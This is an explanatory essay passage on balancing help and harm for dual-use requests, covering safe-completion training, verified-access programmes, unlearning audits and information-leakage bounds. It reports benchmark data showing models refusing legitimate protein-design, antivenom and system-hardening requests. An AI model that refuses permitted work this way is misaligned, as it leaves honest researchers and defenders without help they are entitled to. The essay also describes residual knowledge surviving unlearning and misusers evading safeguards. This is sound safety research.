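More generally, extra detail is worth giving if π/(1 − π) is less than the extra benefit divided by the extra harm. Going from the explanation to the proof of concept adds 3 units of benefit and 100 of harm, so the proof of concept is worth giving only if fewer than about 2.9% of senders are misusers. Going on to the exploit adds 1 unit of benefit and 2,000 of harm, so the exploit is worth giving only if there are more than 2,000 honest senders for each misuser. A refusal is best only if misusers make up more than 75%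 of senders. If every harm were ten times as large, the best answer at π = 1% would be the explanation instead of the proof of concept.

Randomizing doesn't help here, since the average value of a mixture of answers can't exceed the value of the best answer in it. It helped earlier because the sanitizer had to stay within a leakage budget, which this calculation doesn't have.

The table also shows the value of knowing the sender's purpose. At π = 1%, a system that recognized every misuser could give the exploit only to honest users, for an average value of 9.9. This is 2 units more than the best single answer for everyone, so a perfect identity check could add at most 2 units per request. At π = 10%, it could add up to 3.8 units.

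### Less specific answers for everyone

The safe-completion training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 teaches the model to adjust how much detail it gives. It can't distinguish between two people who send the same text, because the model computes its answer from that text. Yuan and colleagues begin by training the model on examples of three kinds of response. The model answers harmless questions directly. If the safety policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational details. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

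Reinforcement learning then uses the reward described in the first section, which multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. A response can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's underlying goal in another way. The model can therefore earn reward by offering alternatives when a direct answer would be unsafe.

OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. Previously, the model had to refuse if the prompt seemed to seek instructions for wrongdoing. Now it must refuse if the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, it may describe car thieves' common methods in broad terms. GPT-5 withheld the currents and resistances when Yuan and colleagues gave it the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full. It referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template with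 symbols instead of numbers.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses per prompt graded by a reasoning model. On dual-use prompts, the share of safe responses was 9 percentage points higher for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. Because those models differ in many ways, the researchers also trained two models that differed only in safety training. In this comparison, safe completions again made responses to dual-use prompts safer, and the safe responses were slightly more helpful.

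Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of GPT-5's responses and 85% of o3's as safe. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. In the matched pair of models, they rated 90% of responses as safe from the model trained with safe completions and 87% from the one trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%.

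The remaining failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

The automated helpfulness scores don't measure how much honest users lose when the model withholds a detail, because the researchers averaged them over safe responses only. If o3 gave a pyrotechnician the right current and the grader marked the response unsafe, the response's value to the pyrotechnician didn't count. A response can also score 3 out of 4 by offering concrete alternatives without giving the requested facts. The human comparison is better evidence because it included unsafe responses, but the reviewers hadn't sent the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what the senders needed.

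Later work has also tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but steers it towards explaining its refusal and suggesting constructive alternatives.

A developer can also give everyone less help by switching to a weaker model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this for biology when it released Claude Fable 5. A classifier detected biology queries and sent almost all of them to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users but thought misuse could be catastrophic. The reasoning is the same as in the table, where a large enough harm outweighs the benefit to honest users even when they far outnumber misusers.

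Anthropic uses vaccines and medicines to show how helpful and harmful information overlap. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to produce a live vaccine against it. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In such cases, an honest researcher needs the dangerous facts, and a more general answer is of little use.

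### Bringing in information about the user

A system needs information from outside the text to give different answers to two users who send the same request. The developer may know something about each user, such as a verified identity or profession. If that information helps predict whether a user is honest, the system can give more detail to users who are more likely to be honest.

In the example with π = 1%, the exploit becomes the best answer for verified users if honest users pass the check at least about 20 times as often as misusers. So an imperfect check can still be useful. If 80% of honest users pass, the developer can tolerate just under 4% of misusers passing, including those who use someone else's account.

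Both companies have built access programmes on this principle. Cybersecurity was an obvious place to start because many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports. OpenAI launched its programme, now called Daybreak, in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Anthropic's equivalent is the *Cyber Verification Program*. In late 2026, the programmes had the following tiers.

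| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | individuals and organizations | code review, malware analysis, checking patches |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | organizations | penetration testing, exploit development |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | individuals and organizations | incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | organizations, up to 75 users each | penetration testing, exploit development |
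| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | organizations, up to 25 users each | authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

These programmes' rules depend on the user's purpose and permission as well as the content of the request. OpenAI prohibits dual-use cyber activities "carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorization", or beyond what the authorization covers. The same penetration test can therefore be allowed for one user and forbidden for another. In every tier, Anthropic rejects some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and any request in which the user states a malicious intent.

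OpenAI measured how much responses to the same requests change with the user's level of access. The requests involved tasks such as developing exploit chains and bypassing authentication. According to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them by default and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, but it made little difference because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refuses such requests. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber separately to refuse fewer of them, so the 95% figure reflects a different model as well as a different level of access.

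Anthropic offers one model with two sets of safeguards. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the general public gets it as Claude Fable 5.1 and vetted users get it as Claude Mythos 5.1. If an ordinary Fable user asks for an exploit, the system redirects the request to an Opus model, but a vetted penetration tester can get help from Mythos with the same request.

In biology, OpenAI gives vetted organizations access to its main models through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must show who they are, which organization they belong to and that their research fits its mission. OpenAI first offered its specialized model, GPT-Rosalind, only in the United States, then opened it to eligible organizations worldwide in September, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals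 access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology. Anthropic described the program as a partnership with the US government in *Expanding support for scientists*.

### Who is left out

Access programmes exclude some honest users. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's two higher tiers, however skilled they are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that only about 40 organizations were getting access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a group of US organizations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to add international partners. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI has been tightening restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions, so a defender's location can also limit their access.

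Both companies have tried to widen access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* describes OpenAI's commitment of $1 billion in credits, access and training to groups such as water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers. The credits make the tools more affordable but don't help a freelance tester who isn't eligible for the tier they need.

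A successful programme can also leave users outside it worse off. Suppose again that π = 1%, that 80% of honest users join the programme and that hardly any misusers get in. The share of misusers among the remaining users rises to 4.8%. The best answer for them is now the explanation instead of the proof of concept they would have received before. A developer who wants to protect these users has to accept more risk from them than the calculation justifies.

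### False credentials, stolen accounts and privacy

A misuser could invent a qualification or an employer. Anthropic therefore asks for sources it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Individuals must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. In OpenAI's biology programme, giving false information on the form breaches the contract, and the company can end access and pursue legal remedies.

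But a genuine credential proves only who someone is. A qualified virologist can have a harmful purpose, and an employee can misuse access that the employer obtained honestly. The checks help if misusers are rarer among verified professionals than among other users, or if people are less willing to misuse a system when they can be identified. OpenAI relies partly on its customers to catch misuse by insiders. Each customer must name someone to monitor use of the programme, and must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours.

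Stolen accounts are a separate problem because the thief inherits the honest user's verification. OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that those who don't comply go back to standard access. Anthropic requires organizations in Defense Access to replace API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, and will ban long-lived keys in that tier from 15 December 2026. These measures make an account harder to steal, but they can't stop its owner from lending it to someone else.

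The programmes also require users to give up some privacy. Besides identity documents, Anthropic requires data retention by default to look for misuse. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April that OpenAI might limit permissive models for customers whose data it doesn't retain. OpenAI knows less about the user, the environment and the purpose in those cases, especially when customers use the models through another company's platform. A security team may have good reasons to object to retention, since its requests can reveal unpatched flaws and details of its network.

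Anthropic responded with a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer does any human review. The system was not yet generally available when Anthropic described the late-2026 tiers, but organizations with an exemption could already use the programme without data retention. This protects a company's secrets from the developer, but makes the developer rely more on the company to investigate its own staff.

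### Do the two groups really send the same requests?

The argument so far is strongest when the text of a request gives no sign of its purpose. Real requests often do, because people reveal how much they know, their surroundings and sometimes their intentions. Even weak evidence can change the best answer. At π = 1%, a feature of the request that is about three times as common among misusers as among honest users makes the explanation a better answer than the proof of concept. But a feature has to be about 20 times as common among honest users to justify the exploit. Wording can therefore justify withholding a detail more easily than providing the most dangerous ones.

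The text of a request does help with the easier cases, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. The company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. In its tests, this cut the number of biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85%, while the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Most of the gain came from better recognition of harmless subjects, such as everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, even when the user was honest.

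Anthropic expects its later cybersecurity update to lead to about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool, partly because it decided to let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities. Allowing more requests can reduce interventions even if predictions of users' purposes don't improve.

Labels for a request's purpose are also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues classified prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious from the text alone, and they call intent "relatively subjective", giving "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example. They note that their classifier marked some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Such labels describe how a request looks to a reader, so a model that predicts them well may still be wrong about the sender's intent. The models Campbell and colleagues tested made this mistake by refusing student defenders more often when the students claimed authorization.

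Misusers can also imitate wording easily. If a certain phrase makes the system more helpful, they can start using it, which moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Anthropic warns that sophisticated misusers already present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Getting a physical security key or a year-old business registration takes more effort than rewording a request, which is the main advantage of using information from outside the text.

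A user's history is harder to fake than a single request. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and disguised the purpose of their work. One used an automatically generated account to reach Claude from an unsupported region through servers in the United States. Other requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Individual requests could look legitimate, but the overall pattern led Anthropic to block access. The case shows that a user's history can reveal a purpose hidden in single requests, but not how often judgments based on history are correct. The pattern also takes time to appear, and the model may already have answered many of the requests by then.

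## How far do useful and dangerous knowledge overlap in practice?

A sanitizer that delivers the whole useful part, U, must leak at least I(U;S), the information U shares with the harmful part, S, so the bounds are restrictive only in subjects where this overlap is large. Calculating I(U;S) for virology or network security would require agreed labels for U and S and a known distribution of requests, and neither exists. Researchers have gathered indirect evidence by removing dangerous subjects from models and checking what else the models lost, and by counting how often safeguards block legitimate work.

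### A vocabulary for overlap

Partial information decomposition divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts. The redundant part is available from either source, two unique parts are each available from only one source, and the synergistic part is available only from both together. The coin toss that decides whether Z names the right version is an example of pure synergy, because neither Z nor the coin reveals anything on its own.

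Let U and S be the sources and the request X the target, and suppose that X determines both. Then

H(U) = redundant + unique to U

H(S) = redundant + unique to S

H(U,S) = redundant + unique to U + unique to S + synergistic.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the last gives

I(U;S) = redundant − synergistic.

These equations have four unknowns, so somebody must define one of the parts before the equations determine the others. Williams and Beer, who introduced the framework, proposed axioms that a measure of redundancy should satisfy, but *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) points out that many different measures satisfy them. The choice of measure matters even in the three-bit example, where U = (a, b) and S = (b, c).

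| Definition of redundancy | Redundant | Unique to U | Unique to S | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer's original measure | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any measure with the "identity property" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The original measure takes the number of bits each source provides about a given request and counts the smaller number as shared. U and S each provide two bits, so the measure counts two bits as shared, although only b appears in both. The identity property rules this out by requiring the shared part to equal I(U;S) whenever the target is just the two sources side by side.

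However, this property causes problems with more than two sources. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) cites a proof that some part can be negative if the measure also satisfies Williams and Beer's axioms. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) attributes the problem to the assumption that the parts must add up to the whole, which it considers incompatible with synergy. Bertschinger and colleagues instead start from unique information, which they define so that a source has it only if it would help someone with some decision more than the other source would. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) lists drawbacks of several rival measures, including that some work only for two sources.

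The minimum leakage is the redundant part minus the synergistic part. That difference is one bit in both rows of the table, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

### Checking what a model has forgotten

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, applied the decomposition to unlearning, which changes a trained model's parameters to remove chosen material. Their sources are the model's internal vectors for the same text before and after unlearning, Z₁ and Z₂. The target, S, is whether the text belongs to the material that the model should forget. They call the information found only in Z₁ "unlearned knowledge" and the redundant information "residual knowledge", so

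I(S;Z₁) = unlearned + residual.

To estimate the residual knowledge, they train two simple classifiers to predict S, one from Z₁ and one from Z₂, and penalize them for disagreeing. The estimate is H(S) minus the lowest average log loss the pair can achieve. This is a lower bound on the residual knowledge, so a low value doesn't show that unlearning succeeded.

Goel and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on profiles of fictitious authors, using three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the Llama model, gradient ascent, which trains a model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text, left 0.41 bits of residual knowledge. A method called RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes unwanted text, left 0.08 bits. A model trained from scratch without the profiles had 0.002 bits.

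The usual test of forgetting compares a model's outputs with those of a model that never saw the material. On this test, with the Gemma model, RMU scored 0.56, below the 0.73 of a method called NPO, although NPO left more than three times as much residual knowledge. Residual knowledge predicted how well attacks could restore the forgotten material, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.71.

The individual figures are less reliable than they look. Unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to the same total for every method, since I(S;Z₁) depends only on the original model. For Llama, the total is 0.63 bits for gradient ascent and 0.89 for RMU, so at least one total is off by 0.13 bits or more, which exceeds all of RMU's residual knowledge. The ranking of the five methods is the same in all three models, so it is more reliable.

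This audit used fictitious people and compared two versions of a model, rather than useful and harmful knowledge. But it affects how to read experiments with dangerous subjects. If a model loses its ability to answer dangerous questions and keeps everything else, the overlap between useful and dangerous knowledge may be small, or the model may still contain the dangerous knowledge.

### Removing dangerous biology

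In principle, removing all information about S also removes at least I(U;S) bits of the useful part. The loss is larger if the method is crude and can be smaller if the removal is incomplete. The damage to neighbouring subjects therefore fairly measures the overlap only if the removal is thorough and precise.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous material out of the training text, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, taken from papers related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the shorter final stage. A weaker version used a classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%.

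The researchers tested dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of harmless questions related to biological threats. Models can often guess the answers. Always choosing the longest one, for example, gives a score of 46%. The researchers therefore excluded questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the choices alone. They also ran a test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing gives a score of 25% on all three tests in the table.

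| Training text | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| weaker filter in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Filtering lowered one measure of dangerous knowledge to about chance and the other about halfway there, with little effect on general knowledge. The filtered models also resisted relearning the dangerous knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. That is more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added afterward could withstand. Filtered models are therefore less likely than unlearned ones to retain hidden dangerous knowledge.

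General knowledge includes law, history and philosophy, which would hardly overlap with dangerous biology. To test knowledge of harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genomics because these subjects had too much in common with the dangerous questions. That makes sense for checking unwanted side effects, but it excludes the subjects where the overlap, I(U;S), is probably largest.

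Useful and dangerous biology share much of their vocabulary. On a varied set of test documents, the filter's list of terms caught 98% of the dangerous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous. The terms include "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and the name of a standard enzyme for copying DNA. The content overlaps less than the vocabulary. The classifier let through nearly half of the documents that the list would have removed in the final stage, and the scores for dangerous knowledge barely changed.

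### Damage to neighbouring subjects

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for damage that standard tests miss. They studied a model that had unlearned dangerous biology through RMU, which lowered its general knowledge score only from 58.5% to 57.4%. The researchers then asked it harmless questions built from keywords in the dangerous papers. An AI grader gave the original model's answers an average of 7.8 out of 10, and the unlearned model's answers an average of 4.5. It gave 45.7% of the unlearned model's answers the lowest score because they were incomplete or made no sense. When asked how virology relates to medicine and other sciences, the unlearned model couldn't give a coherent answer.

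Ko and colleagues started with 1,000 such questions but kept only 105, discarding the others because they were invalid or could be answered from the dangerous papers. They suspect that so many dropped out because the papers contain a lot of harmless science, which is itself a sign of overlap. In a further search, they trained another model to find questions that the unlearned model would fail. The unlearned model gave the worst possible answer to 98.7% of them, so many gaps exist, but the search didn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into one.

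Some of this damage may come from the method rather than the overlap. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues made a model unlearn answers about subjects such as drug abuse and weapons, then trained it on harmless questions it could no longer answer. Its average score on neighbouring questions rose from 3.5 to 7.5, but the share of harmful responses also rose, from zero to 10%, or to 90% with a different training objective.

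When they instead repeated the unlearning with some of the lost questions added to the material to preserve, the score reached 6.1 with no harmful responses, so at least part of the original loss was avoidable. But 100 of the 161 test questions were in the preserved material, and the score dropped to 2.4 in the next round and recovered only to 4.7 in the round after that.

Other methods also suggest that crude removal exaggerates the overlap. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared three ways to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. One filter dropped only biology articles, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. The third method steered what the model learned from biology articles into a designated set of parameters. For any given loss of other knowledge, including knowledge of subjects close to biology, this method removed more biology than either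 filter.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the one to keep, because testing dangerous abilities would take larger models. It finds that models can learn a subject from short passages within documents on other topics, so a filter that can only drop whole documents must discard a lot of harmless text to catch those passages.

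### How often safeguards block legitimate work

A safeguard may block a legitimate request because the request contains what a harmful answer needs, or because the safeguard reacts to the wrong features. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) helps distinguish these explanations with 47 sets of prompts, each containing three versions of the same protein-design task. One version concerns an ordinary human protein, another a protein from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third a toxin or a protein from an organism under the strictest controls. The researchers, from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested 19 models in May 2026.

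| Model | Refused, human protein | Refused, serious pathogen | Refused, toxin or strictly controlled organism | Difference between last and first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

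The last column has the same form as the adversary's advantage in the limit on error rates. A value of 0.79 for one model means the risk level of these prompts is easy to infer from the text, so overlap can't explain why other models refused most of the tasks about human proteins. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had answered, and 21 of them were about human proteins. The type of task also mattered, since the four Claude models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein but 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

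The high refusal rates for toxins aren't necessarily correct, because these prompts also describe legitimate research. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of a treatment. Weidener and colleagues used 15 separate prompts with openly harmful aims to check whether the models would refuse when they should. Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models refused these every time, while three of the 19 models almost never did.

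Distinguishing legitimate from harmful requests is harder when the danger isn't in the wording. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) compares 61 tasks based on published research with 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard, usually in an attached file. One of the research-based tasks is a request for molecules that bind to a named cobra toxin, as in developing an antivenom. One of the hazardous tasks is a request for instructions on producing "the protein in the FASTA file", which is a toxin.

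Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the research tasks and from 1% to 62% for the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused the research tasks more often. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91, so the systems differed much more in how readily they refused than in how well they recognized danger. Most refusals came from filters that screened the request before the model could examine the files. For GPT-5.5, for example, filters blocked 40% of the research tasks and the model itself refused another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues don't consider every research task completely safe, so a refusal isn't always a mistake. But a filter that blocks an antivenom task and allows a toxin task is responding to words the two tasks share.

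Developers also block some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic describes a safety margin around Fable 5's biology classifier, within which the system blocks content that is very likely benign. The margin was especially wide at launch, so the number of blocked requests then reflected Anthropic's caution more than the overlap between useful and dangerous knowledge.

Low error rates can also be misleading. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens genome-editing plans. The system refused none of 288 legitimate plans, so the 95% upper bound on its refusal rate for such plans is about 1%. But the plans follow fixed templates that vary only the genome location, inserted material and cell type, so the result may not extend to requests in a user's own words. It also doesn't measure how many dangerous plans the system catches.

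### Small and large overlaps

I(U;S) can't exceed either H(U) or H(S). It is therefore small if a subject offers a misuser little, and also if honest users need little from it. The three groups of prompts in Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, show how this might look in biology:

- Related biology covers harmless subjects and high-level or widely known facts about risky ones. H(S) is low here, and the authors think models should never refuse these questions.
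- The highest-risk group includes instructions for obtaining dangerous pathogens or evading the checks on orders of synthetic DNA. H(U) is low because few honest users need such instructions.
- The group in between covers general methods of engineering viruses, measuring pathogens and growing them through repeated generations. Vaccine researchers and misusers may need the same details, so I(U;S) can be large.

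Marshall and colleagues argue that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe. They illustrate this with a conceptual diagram, not a measurement, and acknowledge that the boundary between safe and dangerous knowledge is currently a gradient. Even if they are right that most of biology is safe to discuss, the overlap may be large for people who work near that boundary, such as virologists.

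The removal experiments fit this pattern. Dangerous biology seems largely separable from general knowledge, but one experiment could not test virology separately because it was too close to the dangerous material, and another clearly damaged knowledge of virology. The overlap with school biology is probably small too, but its size is hard to estimate because two listed terms are enough to get a harmless document removed.

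None of these removal experiments targeted cybersecurity or chemistry. In cybersecurity, the overlap appears to depend more on the task than the subject. Explaining a flaw requires few of the details needed to exploit it, but a penetration tester needs the exploit itself. In the student defence competition, Campbell and colleagues found that models refused system hardening requests most often (43.8%), followed by malware analysis requests (34.3%). Hardening a system means closing off ways to attack it, which seldom requires a working attack, while malware analysts have to understand in detail how malicious code works. The overlap is therefore probably larger for malware analysis, even though the models refused hardening requests more often. The models were also 2.72 times as likely to refuse requests with security keywords as requests with the same meaning in neutral words, which again suggests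 that vocabulary affects refusals.

### Knowledge in the model and details in the request

The removal experiments all change the model, while a sanitizer changes the request. The experiments measure how closely two bodies of knowledge are connected in training text or in a model's parameters. I(U;S) concerns the information a request contains about each answer, so it can differ widely from the overlap the experiments measure. For example, a student's question about what viruses are made of may contain no detail that a misuser needs, even though useful and dangerous knowledge overlap heavily in that subject. An ordinary office network is a much safer subject, but if the user pastes in the network's layout, a repair and an attack may both depend on it.

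The units also differ. Converting a 12-point drop on a test of dangerous biology into bits of leakage requires knowing how the questions relate to actual requests. The tests weight every question equally, even though one missing step may be enough to stop an attack.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data does nothing to reduce I(S;Z), because the model can still use dangerous details supplied in a request. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions about biological threats, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text largely prevented them from using the summary, but no defence withstood further training on dangerous papers combined with the summary in the prompt.

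## What changes when a misuser can ask many questions?

The limits so far apply to a single request, but a misuser can send many. The sanitizer that names the class of flaw in a random fifth of requests leaks 0.1 bits about the product version per request. If the misuser sends the same request ten times and the sanitizer makes a fresh random choice each time, it names the class at least once with a probability of 89%. The ten representations together leak about 0.45 bits, nearly all of the half bit that the class reveals about the version. The sanitizer could reuse its first choice for repeated requests, but it would also have to recognize reworded ones.

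A misuser can also ask different questions whose answers can be combined. Glukhov and colleagues built their framework for this case. The reader is now the misuser instead of the model, so S is the answer to a harmful question, which he doesn't yet know. Each of the model's answers may shift his beliefs about S, even if each is acceptable on its own.

Glukhov and colleagues call a misuser who learns from many answers together an inferential adversary. They contrast this with a security adversary, who wants to force a forbidden output, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training). A developer can check each output for forbidden content, but this doesn't show how much someone has learned from all of them together.

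### Counting only harmful conclusions

Let B be the set of values of S that count as harmful conclusions. If the question asks for malware, for instance, B contains every working piece of malware. Suppose that an answer a changes the misuser's probability for s from p(s) to p(s|a). The impermissible information leakage is then

Σ p(s|a) log₂ (p(s|a)/p(s)), summed over s in B.

The logarithm alone is the same for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% as for a rise from 10% to 90%, since both multiply the probability by nine. Multiplying it by the final probability gives 0.03 bits for the first rise and 2.85 bits for the second.

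The average of this sum over all possible answers is the expected leakage, written L(S;A) here. Mutual information, I(S;A), is the same average, but with every value of S included in the sum. Glukhov and colleagues leave out the harmless values because a developer has no reason to object if a misuser becomes certain of a harmless conclusion. Suppose S has four equally likely values and only one is harmful. An answer that always reveals S carries 2 bits of mutual information but only 0.5 bits of harmful leakage, because the misuser reaches a harmless conclusion in three cases out of four.

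For a single answer, this partial sum can give odd results. If the probability of the only harmful conclusion falls from 80% to 40%, the score is −0.4 bits. If the probability falls to zero, the score is 0, so refuting the conclusion scores higher than casting doubt on it.

Expected leakage, the average over answers, is never negative. For each s, the values of p(s|a) average to p(s), and x log x is convex, so every value of S contributes at least zero to the average. Expected leakage also never exceeds I(S;A), which adds the contributions of the harmless values. Processing the answers, for example by summarizing them, can't increase expected leakage.

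These properties hold only if the misuser's probabilities match how often the answers really occur. If he is wrongly convinced of a harmful conclusion and truthful answers make him less sure, his average leakage can be negative.

### A budget for many answers

A censorship mechanism is any rule, possibly randomized, that changes the model's answer before the user receives it. Glukhov and colleagues call such a rule an information censorship mechanism, for k questions and a leakage budget of ε, if the expected leakage from all k answers together is at most ε. This must hold for every set of k questions and every prior belief in a collection that the developer specifies. Because the limit applies to the average leakage over possible answers, a mechanism that meets it can still give a rare answer that reveals everything.

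Testing every set of k questions is impractical because the number of sets grows so quickly. A composition theorem is meant to let the developer test single answers instead. If each answer on its own leaks at most ε, the theorem gives

L(S;A₁,…,A_k) ≤ kε + Σ L(A_j;A₁,…,A_{j−1}|S), summed over j from 2 to k.

The second term measures how much each answer depends on the earlier ones when S is known. It is zero if S determines every answer, or if the answers are independent given S.

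The dependence term can matter more than the budget, because two answers can together reveal what neither reveals alone, like the coin toss and the product version in the earlier example. For example, one answer might give the order in which a document lists two components, and another might give the position of the flawed component in that list. If both orders are equally likely, each answer meets a budget of zero, but the two together identify the flawed component and so leak one bit.

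The proof starts from the chain rule. For mutual information, what the second answer adds to the first is

I(S;A₂|A₁) = I(S;A₂) + I(A₁;A₂|S) − I(A₁;A₂).

The last term is subtracted and is never negative, so dropping it gives an upper bound. But for harmful leakage, the corresponding term sums over only the harmful values of S, and that partial sum can be negative. The proof replaces it with the full sum, so the theorem doesn't hold as stated.

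Two answers can leak more than twice as much as one. In one example, the harmful conclusion is that a certain method works, and a misuser thinks there is an 80% chance that it does. Each answer has an independent 50% chance of being "yes" if the method works and no chance if it doesn't. One answer leaks 0.024 bits. Two answers leak 0.058 bits, which is more than the 0.047 bits expected from doubling the leak from one.

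The theorem needs the stronger condition that the developer's collection of prior beliefs includes every belief the misuser can reach along the way. Each new independent answer then adds at most ε, whatever the earlier answers were. In the example, one "no" lowers the misuser's belief to 67%, and the next answer then leaks 0.057 bits, so the budget per answer must be at least that high. This version also covers a misuser who chooses each question after reading the previous answer, whereas the original assumes he fixes all the questions in advance.

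A developer could also cap mutual information, for which adding the amounts from each answer gives a correct upper bound on the total. In the example, the two answers carry 0.17 bits each and 0.32 bits together, which is less than the sum of 0.34. This cap is stricter because it also counts harmless conclusions.

### Answering at random

To show that such mechanisms exist, Glukhov and colleagues describe one that returns the model's answer with probability t and an empty answer otherwise. The choice doesn't depend on the question or the answer, so an empty answer reveals nothing, and the expected leakage is t times what it would be without the mechanism. Setting

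t = ε / (leakage of the worst answer),

or t = 1 if this ratio exceeds 1, keeps every answer within the budget.

Suppose the worst answer leaks 2 bits and the developer allows a total of 0.1 bits over ten independent questions. The budget per question is 0.1/10 = 0.01 bits, so t = 0.01/2 = 0.005, which means the model answers 0.5% of the time. If empty answers are worthless, honest users also get only 0.5% of the benefit they would otherwise get. To keep the same total over 500 questions, the model could answer only one question in 10,000.

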